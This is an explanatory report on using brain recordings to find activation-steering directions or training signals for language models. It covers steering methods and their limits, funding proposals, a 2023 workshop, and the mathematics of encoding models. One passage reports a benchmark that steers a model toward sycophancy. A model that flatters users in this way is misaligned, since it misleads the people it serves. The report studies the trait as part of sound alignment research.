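# Using brain recordings to steer AI models toward human intentions

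## Activation steering and brain recordings

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Researchers pick a property of text, such as caution or politeness, find the pattern of activations that goes with it, and add that pattern at a strength they choose. The model's weights, which are set during training, stay the same. Brain recordings also represent activity as numbers, measured with scanners, sensors on or near the scalp, or implanted electrodes. When a person and a model are given the same sentences, researchers can fit a map from one set of numbers to the other.

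Some researchers hope to use such maps for alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what people intend. People often intend more than they say, and a system that learns only from their words and ratings can miss the rest. If brain activity reflects some of what they leave unsaid, a recording might show which pattern inside a model corresponds to what a person meant, and steering could then push the model toward that pattern. The question is whether brain recordings can identify a better steering direction than text and labels already do.

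### Steering by a difference of means

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, has 34 layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand entries long. This list is called an activation (or a hidden state or representation). An activation is a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers, and a direction in that space is like a direction on a map, but with more dimensions.

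Steering relies on an observation about this space: many properties that people can name seem to lie along roughly straight lines in it. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis from Tübingen, lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment among the examples. To find such a line, most researchers use a difference of means, which *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) made standard. The recipe starts from pairs of prompts. Both members of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter that shows the wanted behaviour and the other with the letter that shows its opposite. The researcher records the activation at the answer letter, at one layer, and averages the differences over all the pairs. In symbols, with h⁺ for activations from the wanted examples, h⁻ for the others and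 α for a multiplier that sets the strength:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is the steering direction, and h′ is the activation that the model carries forward in place of h.

Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers each, and someone wanted the model to write more cautiously. Two cautious texts give the activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), which average to (4, 3). Two confident texts give (0, 1) and (2, 3), which average to (1, 2). Subtracting the confident average from the cautious one gives the steering direction (3, 1). When the model writes something new, the same layer computes (2, 5) for the current token. Adding the steering direction with a multiplier of 0.5 changes this activation to (3.5, 5.5). A multiplier of 2 changes it to (8, 7), which is well outside anything the four example texts produced, and the later layers must still process it.

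The same vector can also detect the property. An activation's score is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the matching entry of the vector. The average cautious text scores 4×3 + 3×1 = 15 and the average confident text scores 5, so an activation counts as cautious if it scores above the halfway mark of 10. But suppose that only the first number tracks caution, while the second tracks the length of the text, and that the cautious examples happened to be longer. Then the 1 in (3, 1) reflects only the difference in length. The new token, at (2, 5), scores 11 and counts as cautious because it comes from a long text, even though its first number is closer to the confident average.

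This mistake is common, and nobody can see it when there are several thousand numbers instead of two. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting sets of text often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as well as in the target concept, so the extracted direction may encode those differences instead. This weakness is the main reason for interest in brain data as an outside check on steering directions.

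### How well steering works without brain data

Difference-of-means steering controls a model much less well than prompting does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested 500 concepts on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A separate language model graded each steered answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: whether the concept appeared, whether the answer still addressed the instruction, and whether it read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low score on any one of them sharply lowers it. Difference-of-means steering averaged 0.239, compared with 0.894 for putting the concept in the prompt. Raising the steering multiplier always made the answers follow their instructions less well.

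When used to detect the concept, the same vector tied for first with two other trained methods. It scored 0.942 at separating texts with the concept from texts without it, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. So a direction can track a property very well and still work poorly for changing it. This will matter for brain data, because a direction that predicts someone's brain activity has so far passed only a test of detection.

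More elaborate steering has since caught up with prompting on some tasks. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt changes a model's activations a lot at some tokens and very little at others, whereas a fixed vector changes them equally at every token. They trained a method to imitate the effect of a prompt by steering at every layer and choosing a strength for each token. On AxBench it scored 1.120 against 1.075 for prompting on the larger Gemma model, and 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller one, though the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. Results on formatting instructions were mixed. Gemma-2-9B followed 85.7% of them with prompting and 71.9% with the best steering method. The plain difference of means, applied at one layer, remained far behind. When the task was to bring out traits such as sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 28.9,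 against 91.5 for prompting at the same level of coherence.

The better method learns by copying successful prompts, so it works only if someone can already put the target into words. It can't learn to steer toward an unstated intention that nobody can describe.

Average results also hide variation between prompts. Braun studied Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of behaviours, some of which earlier work had steered successfully and others not. On individual prompts, steering can have a negligible effect or the opposite of the intended one. Braun found steering more reliable where the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and where the two sets of examples separated cleanly along the resulting vector. Where they did not, he suspects that a straight line represents the behaviour poorly. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) reports that, even before stress testing, many steering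 methods fail to control the model reliably or do so only by reducing its abilities. In the stress tests, rewriting the request in Base64, which encodes text as a string of letters and digits without changing its content, degraded steering more consistently than any other disturbance. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) notes that nearly all evaluations stop after a single prompt and answer, so long conversations remain mostly untested.

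Steering toward one behaviour tends to change others too. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built difference-of-means directions for 67 behaviours on three open models. Depending on the model, between 47 and 52 of the directions reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. A judge model then scored every steered text on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, while random directions moved the scores by about 0.007 points. The side effects were often asymmetric. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The angle between two directions explained at most 23% of these effects, so checking that a new direction points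 away from the dangerous ones is not enough to vet it, whatever its source.

Even a clear change in the intended behaviour does not prove that the direction is specific to the intended concept. The usual evidence is that random directions have less effect. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) explain in *SteerCheck* that this evidence is weak because, in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction of interest and so is easy to beat. They added a harder comparison, which keeps the same pairs of examples, randomly flips the sign of each pair's difference and then averages the differences. When they tested a vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, none of 320 random directions matched its effect, but four of 320 sign-flipped ones exceeded it, and the vector missed the threshold they had set in advance. However, all four of those directions pointed nearly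 the same way as the original (cosines above 0.80), so they are hardly distinct alternatives to it. The results support the claim that the vector does more than a random direction, but its specificity remains unproven.

### What brain recordings measure

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygenation, which rises and falls with the activity of nearby neurons. It locates activity to within one or a few millimetres, but the blood response peaks 3 to 6 seconds after neural activity begins, according to *Brain-computer interface*, a review for clinicians. In that time, a person speaking at an ordinary rate of 150 words a minute says 8 to 15 words. An fMRI scan therefore mixes the responses to most of a sentence, whereas a language model computes a separate activation for every token.

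Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the head. Both track brain activity to the millisecond but locate its source imprecisely. EEG is less precise than MEG because the head's uneven electrical conductivity distorts the voltages, as *Whole-Head Noninvasive Brain Signal Measurement System with High Temporal and Spatial Resolution* explains. EEG is cheap and portable, while MEG needs an elaborate installation.

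Implanted electrodes record from inside the skull. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* reviews such recordings in people. It describes grids on the surface of the brain and probes inside it, which pool the activity of many neurons over several cubic millimetres, and microwires, which pick up single neurons. Most of the patients have epilepsy and need surgeons to find the source of their seizures, so who takes part and where the electrodes go depend on medical need rather than research aims.

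| Method | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time | Language data per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI | Blood oxygenation | A millimetre or a few | Seconds | About 1 to 6 hours |
| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Millimetres at best | Milliseconds | Often about 1 hour; 80 hours for one person |
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Centimetres | Milliseconds | About half an hour in one large dataset |
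| Implanted electrodes | Voltages on or in the brain | Several cubic millimetres, down to single neurons | Milliseconds or less | Depends on the patient's treatment |

The quantity in the last column limits most of the experiments. According to *A Pre-trained Framework for Multilingual Brain Decoding Using Non-invasive Recordings* (2025), SMN4Lang, a Chinese dataset of people listening to stories, has 12 participants with 6 hours each of fMRI and MEG, which is considered a lot. The paper also lists an fMRI collection in English, Chinese and French with 112 participants and 1.5 hours each. *LibriBrain* (2025) describes an EEG dataset of 334 people who averaged 30 minutes. *LibriBrain100* (2026) offers 80.5 hours of MEG from one listener, recorded with 306 sensors, and about 44 minutes from each of 32 others.

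Six hours of speech at 150 words a minute comes to 54,000 words, about the length of a short novel. The survey *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) estimates that improving on large models will probably take at least tens of hours of data per person, and ideally hundreds, because the recordings are so noisy. Almost every language dataset is too small by that standard. A dataset with eighty hours from one listener may support a good map of that listener, but it remains unclear how much of the map holds for anyone else.

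### Encoding models, decoders and two meanings of alignment

An encoding model is a fitted map that predicts brain activity from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher plays a story to a person in a scanner, runs the same story through a language model, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries to each point in the brain. The usual fitting method is ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The language model's brain score measures how well the map predicts brain activity for a stretch of story that was not used in the fitting. A decoder instead uses brain activity to predict a word, a stimulus, a judgement or an intended act. *Cephalonauts One* (2026), a dataset of fMRI recordings of people listening to speech, presents encoding and decoding as closely related, which is fair as neuroscience, but they yield different things for steering.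 A decoder produces a guess about the person, while an encoding model comes with a list of weights over the activation's entries, which is itself a direction in activation space.

Neuroscientists often call a high brain score "brain alignment", as in the title of the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), and *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) uses "brain misalignment" for the opposite. This report uses "alignment" only in the AI safety sense, which is whether a system does what people intend, and uses "brain score" or "fit" for resemblance to brains. A system can have either property without the other. A model might predict a reader's brain activity well because both represent the same words, and then ignore what the reader asked for. A pocket calculator does what its user intends but does not resemble a brain. Even a perfect copy of a human brain would not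 guarantee alignment, since, as Mineault and colleagues concede, people wage war, show systematic biases and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries.

### Three places where brain data can enter

Brain data can supply the steering direction. In *Brain-Grounded Axes for Reading and Steering LLM States*, Andric (2025) extracted a set of axes from MEG recordings of people listening to stories, then fitted a map to those axes from the activations of TinyLlama, a very small open model. To steer the model, Andric added the map's weights for one axis to its activations as it generated text. This is basic steering, with one fixed vector at one layer. Andric compared this vector with a difference-of-means vector and with random directions, which Luo and colleagues consider too easy to beat as a control.

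Brain-tuning uses the recordings as a training target, changing a model's weights so that its activations predict the recordings better. Mineault and colleagues classify this as process supervision, which rewards a model for the steps it takes as well as for its final answer. Their reasoning is that brain data reflect how a person arrived at a response. Brain-tuning is more invasive than steering because the changes to the weights persist, along with any side effects, whereas a steering vector affects the model only while it is being added.

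The third use of brain recordings is as feedback. A person watches or reads what an AI system produced, a decoder turns their brain response into a score, and training uses that score in place of a rating. EEG suits this use because it is fast and a person can wear it at a desk. People sometimes call this approach reinforcement learning from brain feedback, a label that Mineault and colleagues considered for their chapter but dropped because many of the chapter's methods use plain supervised learning. For the other two uses, researchers can derive a direction or a training target from a handful of volunteers in advance, and later users don't need a sensor. Feedback requires recording the person whose reaction counts while they react.

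### What an anchor would have to add

In this literature, an anchor is an outside measurement that fixes which direction in a model corresponds to a human state, independently of text and labels. In the example of the cautious texts, the difference of means gave (3, 1), and the better direction was (3, 0). If recordings of readers' brains tracked caution and not length, a map fitted to them could favour (3, 0) even if nobody had noticed the difference in length. But someone who had noticed it could get the same result without recordings, by choosing examples of equal length. An anchor therefore has to work better than carefully chosen text. To test this, researchers could use the same passages to build one direction from labels and another from brain recordings, then compare how much each changes the behaviour for the same amount of collateral change. They would also have to remove the influence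 of word counts, grammatical categories and other text features from the brain-derived direction, because otherwise the recordings may add nothing that wasn't already in the text.

A harder limit applies to states that the text does not reveal. If two people type the same request, but one wants a quick answer and the other a thorough one, the model computes the same activations for both. No map from those activations to brain activity can distinguish the two people, however good the recordings are. An encoding model can capture only the part of the brain's response that the text determines. To use the rest, a system would need to record the particular user's brain at the time, which would make it a brain-computer interface rather than a better way to label steering directions.

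Simply asking people is an alternative to recording their brains. Mineault and colleagues think brain recordings could be worth their price if they provide information that behaviour cannot reveal, or if they deliver more bits per dollar than behaviour does. The second condition looks unpromising for the common methods. They cite estimates of 39 bits a second for speech and about 10 for a wide range of other behaviour, while the best rates they found were 6.95 for decoding text from fMRI and 1.31 for spelling freely with EEG. One EEG system reached 16.86, but it depends on the brain's response to a flickering display, which they regard as less relevant to training AI systems. fMRI also needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet, so they reserve it for proofs of concept. Their candidates for larger collections are implants and functional ultrasound, a newer method that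 is still slow in practice. The case for using fMRI, MEG and EEG therefore rests almost entirely on information that people cannot or will not give in any other way.

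## The proposals to connect brain states with model activations

In 2023, Lisa Thiergart and David Dalrymple sought money on Manifund, a website where donors fund research projects, to test whether a simple map can translate a person's brain state into a pattern of model activations. Thiergart had co-written the original paper on steering GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI language model, and had worked for a brain-computer interface start-up. Dalrymple had studied systems neuroscience at Harvard and had suggested the experiment before he saw the steering results. Later proposals mostly use brain recordings to train a model instead of steering it, but they are based on the same hope that recordings contain something about human values that is missing from text and ratings.

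### Translating a brain state into a steering vector

Thiergart and Dalrymple's hypothesis was that simple mappings can link some aspects of human brain states to the representations inside language models. As an argument, it has three premises:

1. Adding a vector to a model's activations can make its text resemble that of people in a particular mental state, as the GPT-2 XL experiments suggested.
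2. A simple linear map can translate one model's representations into another's, as other researchers had recently reported.
3. Brain recordings are enough like a model's representations for the same kind of map to work between a brain and a model.

If all three are true, a brain scan can supply a steering vector. Write b for the list of numbers from a scan, and W for a fitted table of weights that turns b into a predicted activation. If b₁ comes from someone in a cautious state and b₀ from the same person in a neutral one, the difference between them gives a steering direction:

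v = W(b₁ − b₀)

The rest is ordinary steering. The map goes in the opposite direction from an encoding model, which predicts the scan from the activations.

The experiment was meant to test the third premise, which is much less secure than the other two. A researcher can run two language models on millions of sentences and read every activation exactly. The models have usually learned from similar text, which may be why their representations match. But an hour in a brain scanner, at a common rate of one image every two seconds, yields only 1,800 noisy images, each covering tens of thousands of points in the brain. W has a weight for every pairing of a point with an entry of the activation. With so many weights and so few images, W can fit the images perfectly and still fail on new ones, so the test has to use recordings that weren't used to fit W.

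Thiergart and Dalrymple expected three benefits. The first was that researchers could steer a model to exhibit the brain states of specific people, so that it better represented their attitudes and opinions. To show that brain recordings add anything, researchers would have to compare this method with giving the model the same people's questionnaire answers.

Thiergart and Dalrymple also hoped to improve reward models. A reward model learns to predict how people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train a language model. Ratings record how people behave on a limited set of examples, so a reward model can learn a pattern that holds for those examples but fails on unfamiliar ones. They thought that a reward model might generalise better if it also had to reproduce the brain states of people making the judgements, because it might learn something closer to the process behind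 those judgements. This depends on the scans capturing that process and not just the content of the text being judged. A reward model could reproduce brain activity related to word meanings very well without learning how people weigh one outcome against another.

The third benefit was a better scientific understanding of where language models behave like people. It is the easiest of the three to obtain, because even a failed map would be informative if the experiment had enough data to find a good one.

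### The planned experiment and what happened to it

The plan was to scan 25 people with fMRI for an hour each. The equipment list included a screen and a rubber keyboard safe to use near the magnet, so participants would presumably read and type. The researchers would first design the task, then find a scanning centre and get ethical approval. After that, they would choose which features to extract from the scans, how to modify the model and how to measure success.

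Scanner time cost 660 dollars an hour, so the 25 hours came to 16,500 dollars out of a total of 244,000. Salaries and the taxes on them came to 158,000 dollars, and the total included a 20% buffer. Doubling the scanning would have raised the total by less than a tenth. Thiergart and Dalrymple regarded 20 to 25 hours as a minimum and wanted as many more as they could get. Spreading those hours over 25 people makes sense for studying how people differ, but it leaves very little data for fitting a map to any one of them. Mineault and colleagues later estimated that tens of hours per person are needed, which suggests that the design would have collected too little data from each person for the first benefit in particular.

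When asked how the project might fail, Thiergart and Dalrymple said that AIs may not make value judgements as humans do, which would make the work a waste of time. This could happen even if the map fitted well, because the hypothesis covers only "some aspects" of brain states. A map that captured only the topic of a sentence would confirm the hypothesis but be useless for alignment. A stricter version would require the map to work for value judgements even after researchers remove whatever the topic and wording already predict.

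Marcus Abramovitch, a funder, gave $15,000. He wrote on Manifund that he lacked the background to judge the project and gave mainly because of the people involved. He later reported that the project had not reached its minimum funding, work had not started, and the money was still in Thiergart's account. She and Dalrymple were going to decide whether to raise more, switch to something cheaper or return the money. Another commenter, Adrian Regenfuss, liked the proposal but doubted that an existing model's activations were flexible enough to connect what might be very alien thinking with human thinking. He would have preferred a plan that also trained models on brain signals, though he recognised that this was asking for much more.

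### What specialists thought of the options in 2023

The proposal was one of many ideas then circulating. In January 2023, 16 technical researchers and other specialists met for two hours to list ways neurotechnology might help with alignment. Dalrymple gave the opening talk. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, a summary its authors call preliminary, participants sorted their ideas into six clusters.

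| Cluster | One approach that participants suggested |
|---|---|
| BCIs to extract human knowledge | Learn a space of values from a huge collection of brain recordings, then insert it into models by steering |
| Neurotechnology to enhance people | Help AI researchers cooperate through brain-to-brain communication |
| Understanding how people form values | Look for innate structures behind moral reasoning and build them into AI |
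| Cyborgism, or mixing human and AI thinking | Condition a model on recordings of people thinking about positive things |
| Whole brain emulation | Run simulated human brains on computers and have them work on alignment |
| BCIs to create a reward signal | Train an AI system on people's brain responses to actions it is considering |

Extraction, cyborgism and reward signals would all feed brain recordings into a model. In the cyborgism example, recordings would replace the written prompt, and participants presumed these would convey complex values more precisely than text. An experiment could test this by giving a model either a recording of a person's thoughts or that person's written account of them.

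Participants then chose breakout groups, each of which ranked the clusters on one criterion. The clusters ranked most useful for alignment also tended to rank as the least feasible and slowest to develop. Cyborgism was an exception: participants thought it hard and slow to develop but not especially useful. Nobody joined the group on cost, so the organisers quickly ranked the clusters on cost themselves and advised readers to treat that ranking with caution.

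These rankings are weak evidence. With only six items, two rankings must correlate nearly perfectly before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and each ranking came from a small group that had just thought of the ideas. The definitions may also have produced some of the pattern. Participants ranked impact assuming each approach was guaranteed to succeed, which favours ambitious approaches that are usually less feasible.

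The worry about time is more persuasive. Participants noted that hardware for recording brains develops slowly, and that the most useful kinds might arrive only after artificial general intelligence. In *Alignment Perspectives @ WBE Workshop 2023*, a talk given the same year at a meeting on whole brain emulation, Thiergart (2023) shortened her own estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five. On that schedule, an experiment with existing scanners is much more promising than one that has to wait for new implants, even if its recordings are worse.

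### Training a model on how people reach their judgements

Mineault and colleagues give the fullest argument for training on brain data. They argue that different processes can produce the same behaviour, so a model trained to copy what people do may find a shortcut that works on familiar cases and fails badly elsewhere. Brain recordings reflect the process as well as the result, so a model that has to match both should have fewer shortcuts. They expect this to matter most where people struggle to label examples or explain what they did, as with moral judgement or intuitions about social situations. They are also interested in whether certain states, such as intent, malice and sycophancy, match behaviour.

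One proposal is to train a language model so that its representations match those of people listening to a podcast. Another is to train a reasoning model to produce "hidden brain tokens", which predict the brain activity of a person working on the same problem, and to base its answer on them. Researchers could also use brain recordings to identify which moves people considered in a game, then train a program that searches through possible moves to consider those moves about as often as people did.

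These proposals require recordings detailed enough to distinguish a good process from a shortcut, and this is the assumption that most needs testing. An fMRI image mixes several seconds of activity. If someone weighs a moral principle and then recalls a similar case, the image may look much like one from a person who only recalled the case. A model could then match the recordings while still taking the shortcut.

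Some of the best evidence the proposals offer involves no brain recordings. In one approach they describe, people judged which pictures in a set of three were most alike. Researchers trained a teacher model on these judgements, had it label a large collection of images and trained other vision models on the labels. Those models learned better from few examples and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images. This supports the idea that information about human thinking can make models more robust, but the information came from people's choices, which cost far less to collect than brain scans. A study of brain data would need to compare training on that data with this kind of training.

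Mineault and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration that training on brain data improves a model in a way directly relevant to safety. They cite an attempt to use fMRI recordings of moral decisions that produced a null result, possibly because it had too little data. They recommend first testing the idea on existing fMRI data, then recording people for more than ten hours each while they make moral and social decisions, for example in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and alliances.

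*Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, written for neuroscientists in The Transmitter by one of the co-authors, argues more broadly that understanding how brains work out what someone means by an ambiguous instruction could help developers build AI systems that do the same. The author would borrow only the brain's useful abilities, and admits that neuroscience understands many of them poorly. But learning how a listener infers an intention is a different project from reading the speaker's intention in a scan. If it succeeded, its results could be used in an AI system that never receives a brain recording.

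### Inferring what the brain is trying to achieve

A more ambitious idea is to use recordings to work out the brain's goals. Developers train a model to minimise a loss function, a formula that measures how badly the model performs. Mineault and colleagues consider whether researchers could infer the functions that brains optimise and give AI systems the desirable ones, such as concern for others, while leaving out aggression or the pursuit of power. They reason that a goal should carry over to new situations better than a copy of the behaviour it produced.

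Different training goals can produce representations that fit the brain equally well. In one example, researchers compared a language model trained to predict the next word with one trained to translate German into English. Both were equally good at predicting the brain activity of podcast listeners, even though the listeners spoke only English. Scores for how well vision models fit the brain also stayed roughly level on nine datasets over six years, while models improved rapidly on other tests. If scores barely distinguish one goal from another, researchers can't find the right goal by looking for a higher score.

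Reward signals offer a more direct route. Dopamine neurons respond to the difference between the reward an animal expected and what it got. In the standard model from reinforcement learning, this prediction error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the future rewards expected before and after a step, and γ discounts later rewards. If a researcher measures an error of 2, knows that the expected values were 5 before and 4 after, and sets γ to 1, the reward must have been 3. But if the value before the step was really 6, the same measurement implies a reward of 4. The calculation therefore requires knowing what the brain expected. Mineault and colleagues add that dopamine signals vary between neurons and depend on internal state, and that the rewards themselves change over a lifetime. Water is very rewarding to a thirsty person and hardly rewarding at all after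 a few glasses.

A proposal by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, conflicts with the 2023 experiment. Byrnes estimates that about 96% of the brain learns its contents from scratch during life, and argues that the result in an adult is too complicated to decipher directly. He would instead study the innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, especially those behind social instincts, and build edited versions into AI. If he is right, mapping an adult's brain states onto a model's activations means working with the part of the brain that is hardest to understand. A fitted map could still be useful, since it can predict things that nobody understands, but it would be hard to know which human values had been transferred to the model.

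### Adding a brain signal to human ratings

*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (Donoso, 2026) proposes training general-purpose models on brain data alongside text and ratings. The paper is purely theoretical, and its author works for a neurotechnology company. All voluntary actions begin in the brain, so a person's observable actions reflect only part of their brain activity. Available brain recordings approximate that activity, and Donoso hypothesizes that they include parts of it that never appear in actions. If so, models trained on the recordings could learn about values, doubts and rejected alternatives that people don't express.

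The hypothesis is almost certainly true as stated, because a recording picks up much activity that never affects what someone says. But it supports the conclusion only if the extra information concerns what people value, researchers can extract it from the noise, and a good interview wouldn't reveal it. Donoso acknowledges that inferring a mental process from activity in a brain region is difficult, and the argument depends on doing so reliably.

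The proposal most relevant to alignment is "reinforcement learning from human brain". Donoso would keep the usual reward model, trained on people's ratings, but would also record the raters' brains and add a signal related to how much they value each answer. The model's training then maximises the average of

r(x, y) + αB(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, r is the reward model's score, and B is now a single number derived from the brain signal. The last term penalises the new model, π, for making answers much more likely than the original model, π₀, did. The multipliers α and β set the weights of the brain signal and the penalty.

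Suppose one answer has a rating score of 0.8 and a brain signal of 0.2, another has 0.6 and 0.9, and both have the same penalty. With α at 0.2, the totals before the penalty are 0.84 and 0.78, so training favours the first answer. With α at 0.5, they are 0.90 and 1.05, so training favours the second. The brain signal changes the preferred answer only if it disagrees with the ratings strongly enough, and the formula doesn't determine whether the signal or the rating is closer to what the person wants. A strong response in a region associated with reward might reveal a preference that the rater was too polite to express, but it could equally be a response to flattery that the rater noticed and correctly marked down. To choose α, researchers would need a separate measure of what people want, such as whether they still endorse the answer after relying on it for a week.

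Companies already pay people to rate answers, so adding EEG to those sessions should cost little more. Training can also average over many raters, whereas a personal device would have to read one brain accurately. But averaging removes the differences between individuals that Thiergart and Dalrymple wanted to capture. EEG is also a poor match for the signals that Donoso hopes to use. The ventral striatum, one of the main regions on his list, lies deep in the brain, and his own comparison of methods describes EEG as covering only the cortex. fMRI can measure activity there, but the raters would have to lie still in a scanner.

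During training, the model also writes many answers that no rater has seen. Donoso suggests using a second model to predict the brain signal for these. The second model would receive only the prompt and answer, so, like an encoding model, it could not detect what a particular user left unsaid.

His other method applies the same idea to reasoning. People would evaluate possible next steps in a problem while a scanner recorded regions involved in planning and control. Training would then penalise steps that produced a signal associated with unreliability, so that the model learned to look for alternatives. Donoso notes that people may work on a hard problem for hours or days, much longer than they can spend in a scanner, and that signals from short puzzles may not carry over to longer problems. He doesn't assume that existing datasets are large enough for either method, and proposes starting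 with models that already predict brain activity before paying for new recordings. At that stage, a simple control would replace the predicted brain signal with one from a model trained on extra ratings of the same answers. If both signals improved the language model equally, there would be little reason to scan raters.

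## What a fit between model and brain can show

The 2023 experiment would have tested whether a simple map can relate brain recordings to a model's activations. Neuroscientists were already fitting such maps from model to brain, and the maps do predict brain activity that wasn't used to fit them. But a map can predict well merely because a model's activations and a reader's brain activity both vary with something uninteresting, such as sentence length. A steering direction taken from that map would partly change sentence length.

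### Building an encoding model

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, built standard encoding models. Five people each listened to about five hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner. The scanner took an image every two seconds, giving 9,189 images per person, and each image covered roughly 90,000 points, or voxels. To allow for the delay in the blood response, the researchers predicted each image from a language model's activations for the words heard 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds earlier.

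Put the activations in a table X, with a row for each image and a column for each entry of the activation. Put the brain responses in a table V, with a row for each image and a column for each voxel. If both tables are centred, so that every column averages zero, ridge regression gives the weights

B = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀV

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the penalty on large weights. Each column of B holds the weights for one voxel. The raw brain score is the correlation between the map's predictions and the real responses to a held-out story, averaged over voxels.

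Even a perfect model's predictions would not correlate with a brain recording at 1, because the same person's brain responds a little differently each time they hear the same story. Researchers estimate the highest correlation a model could reach, called the noise ceiling, by repeating the story. Antonello and Huth played their test story to each person five times. Suppose two recordings of one voxel's response to the same story correlate at 0.16. Then about 16% of the variance in a single recording is repeatable, and the noise ceiling is √0.16, or 0.4. A model with a raw correlation of 0.3 reaches 75% of that ceiling. It explains 9% of the variance in the recording, which is 56% of the repeatable part. Averaging five recordings before the comparison would raise the raw correlation to about 0.52 with the same model. Because these numbers differ so much, readers need to know which one a brain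 score is.

Raw scores are often very low. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT2-XL explained about 3.4% of the variance in a widely used set of fMRI recordings. Normalised scores depend on how varied the stimuli are. *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) reports that models account for about 76% of the explainable variance across two kinds of logic problem, but only about 27% within either kind.

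The ceiling treats differences between hearings as noise, including boredom on the third playing or a thought the listener had only once. This makes sense for studying how brains process stories, but for alignment it may discard the most useful part of the recording, because what a person wants on one occasion may not recur when they hear the same text again.

### From a brain pattern to a steering direction

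To turn an encoding model's weights into a steering direction, let v be a pattern of brain activity, with one number per voxel, such as the difference between a person's average scans in a cautious and a neutral state. Mapping it back into the model means adding up the voxels' weights, each multiplied by its entry in v. With d for the resulting steering direction,

d = Bv = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ(Vv)

The brain data appear only in Vv, which contains one number per stimulus: how strongly the brain's response to that stimulus matched the pattern. However many voxels the scanner recorded, this is all that remains of them. A standard identity in matrix algebra then gives

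d = Xᵀa, where a = (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Vv)

So d is a weighted sum of the rows of X, which are the model's activations for the stimuli, and the recordings determine only the weights, a.

When there are fewer stimuli than entries in an activation, such sums cannot reach most of the space. In the larger of two experiments that Feghhi and colleagues analysed, people read 384 sentences, while an activation in GPT2-XL has 1,600 entries. After centring, the sums cover at most 383 dimensions, leaving at least 1,217 out of reach, whatever the recordings contain. Removing the penalty does not help. In *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) explain that regression without a penalty returns the smallest weights that fit the data, which are also a weighted sum of activations. The same limit applies to Thiergart and Dalrymple's map from brain to model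 if it is fitted by ridge regression, because every activation it predicts is then a weighted sum of the activations used to fit it.

The difference of means is also a weighted sum of activations, with one positive weight for all the wanted examples and one negative weight for all the others. If the two groups are the same size, and Vv is +1 for each wanted example and −1 for the rest, then with a very large penalty d points in the same direction as the difference of means. A recording therefore serves as a set of labels. It gives each sentence a value on a continuous scale instead of putting it in one of two categories, though a labeller could also be asked to grade sentences this way.

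For a toy case, take three sentences and a model whose activations have four numbers, tracking caution, formality, length and flattery in that order. After centring, the activations are (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, −1, 1, 0) and (−2, 0, −2, 0). Caution and length rise and fall together, and no sentence is more flattering than another. Two people, Ana and Ben, read the sentences in a scanner. For comparison, someone makes up three random numbers in place of a recording. With λ set to 3, the formulas give:

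| Source of brain data | Match with the pattern, Vv | Weights on the activations, a | Direction, d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (6, 0, −6) | (0.8, −0.4, −0.4) | (1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0) |
| Ben | (0, 6, −6) | (−0.4, 0.8, −0.4) | (1.2, −1.2, 1.2, 0) |
| Random numbers | (−9, 6, 3) | (−1.6, 1.4, 0.2) | (−0.6, −3, −0.6, 0) |

Every direction has equal entries for caution and length, and zero for flattery. Ana's brain might respond to caution and not at all to length, but we couldn't tell that from these sentences. The recordings do determine how much formality enters the direction and with which sign. But adding a short, cautious fourth sentence would do more to separate caution from length than using a better scanner.

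The made-up numbers also produced a steering direction. Because this direction is built from the model's own activations, steering along it may well change what the model writes. A brain-derived direction therefore has to outperform directions built from the same activations with fake or scrambled recordings, which is a harder test than outperforming random directions in the whole activation space. Xiao and colleagues steer along a direction of this general form and include a control with random signals.

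More data reduces the problem. Antonello and Huth had 9,189 brain images per person, and the activations of GPT-2 Small, one of their models, have only 768 entries, so the weighted sums can in principle reach every direction. Properties that nearly always occur together in the stories will still be hard to separate.

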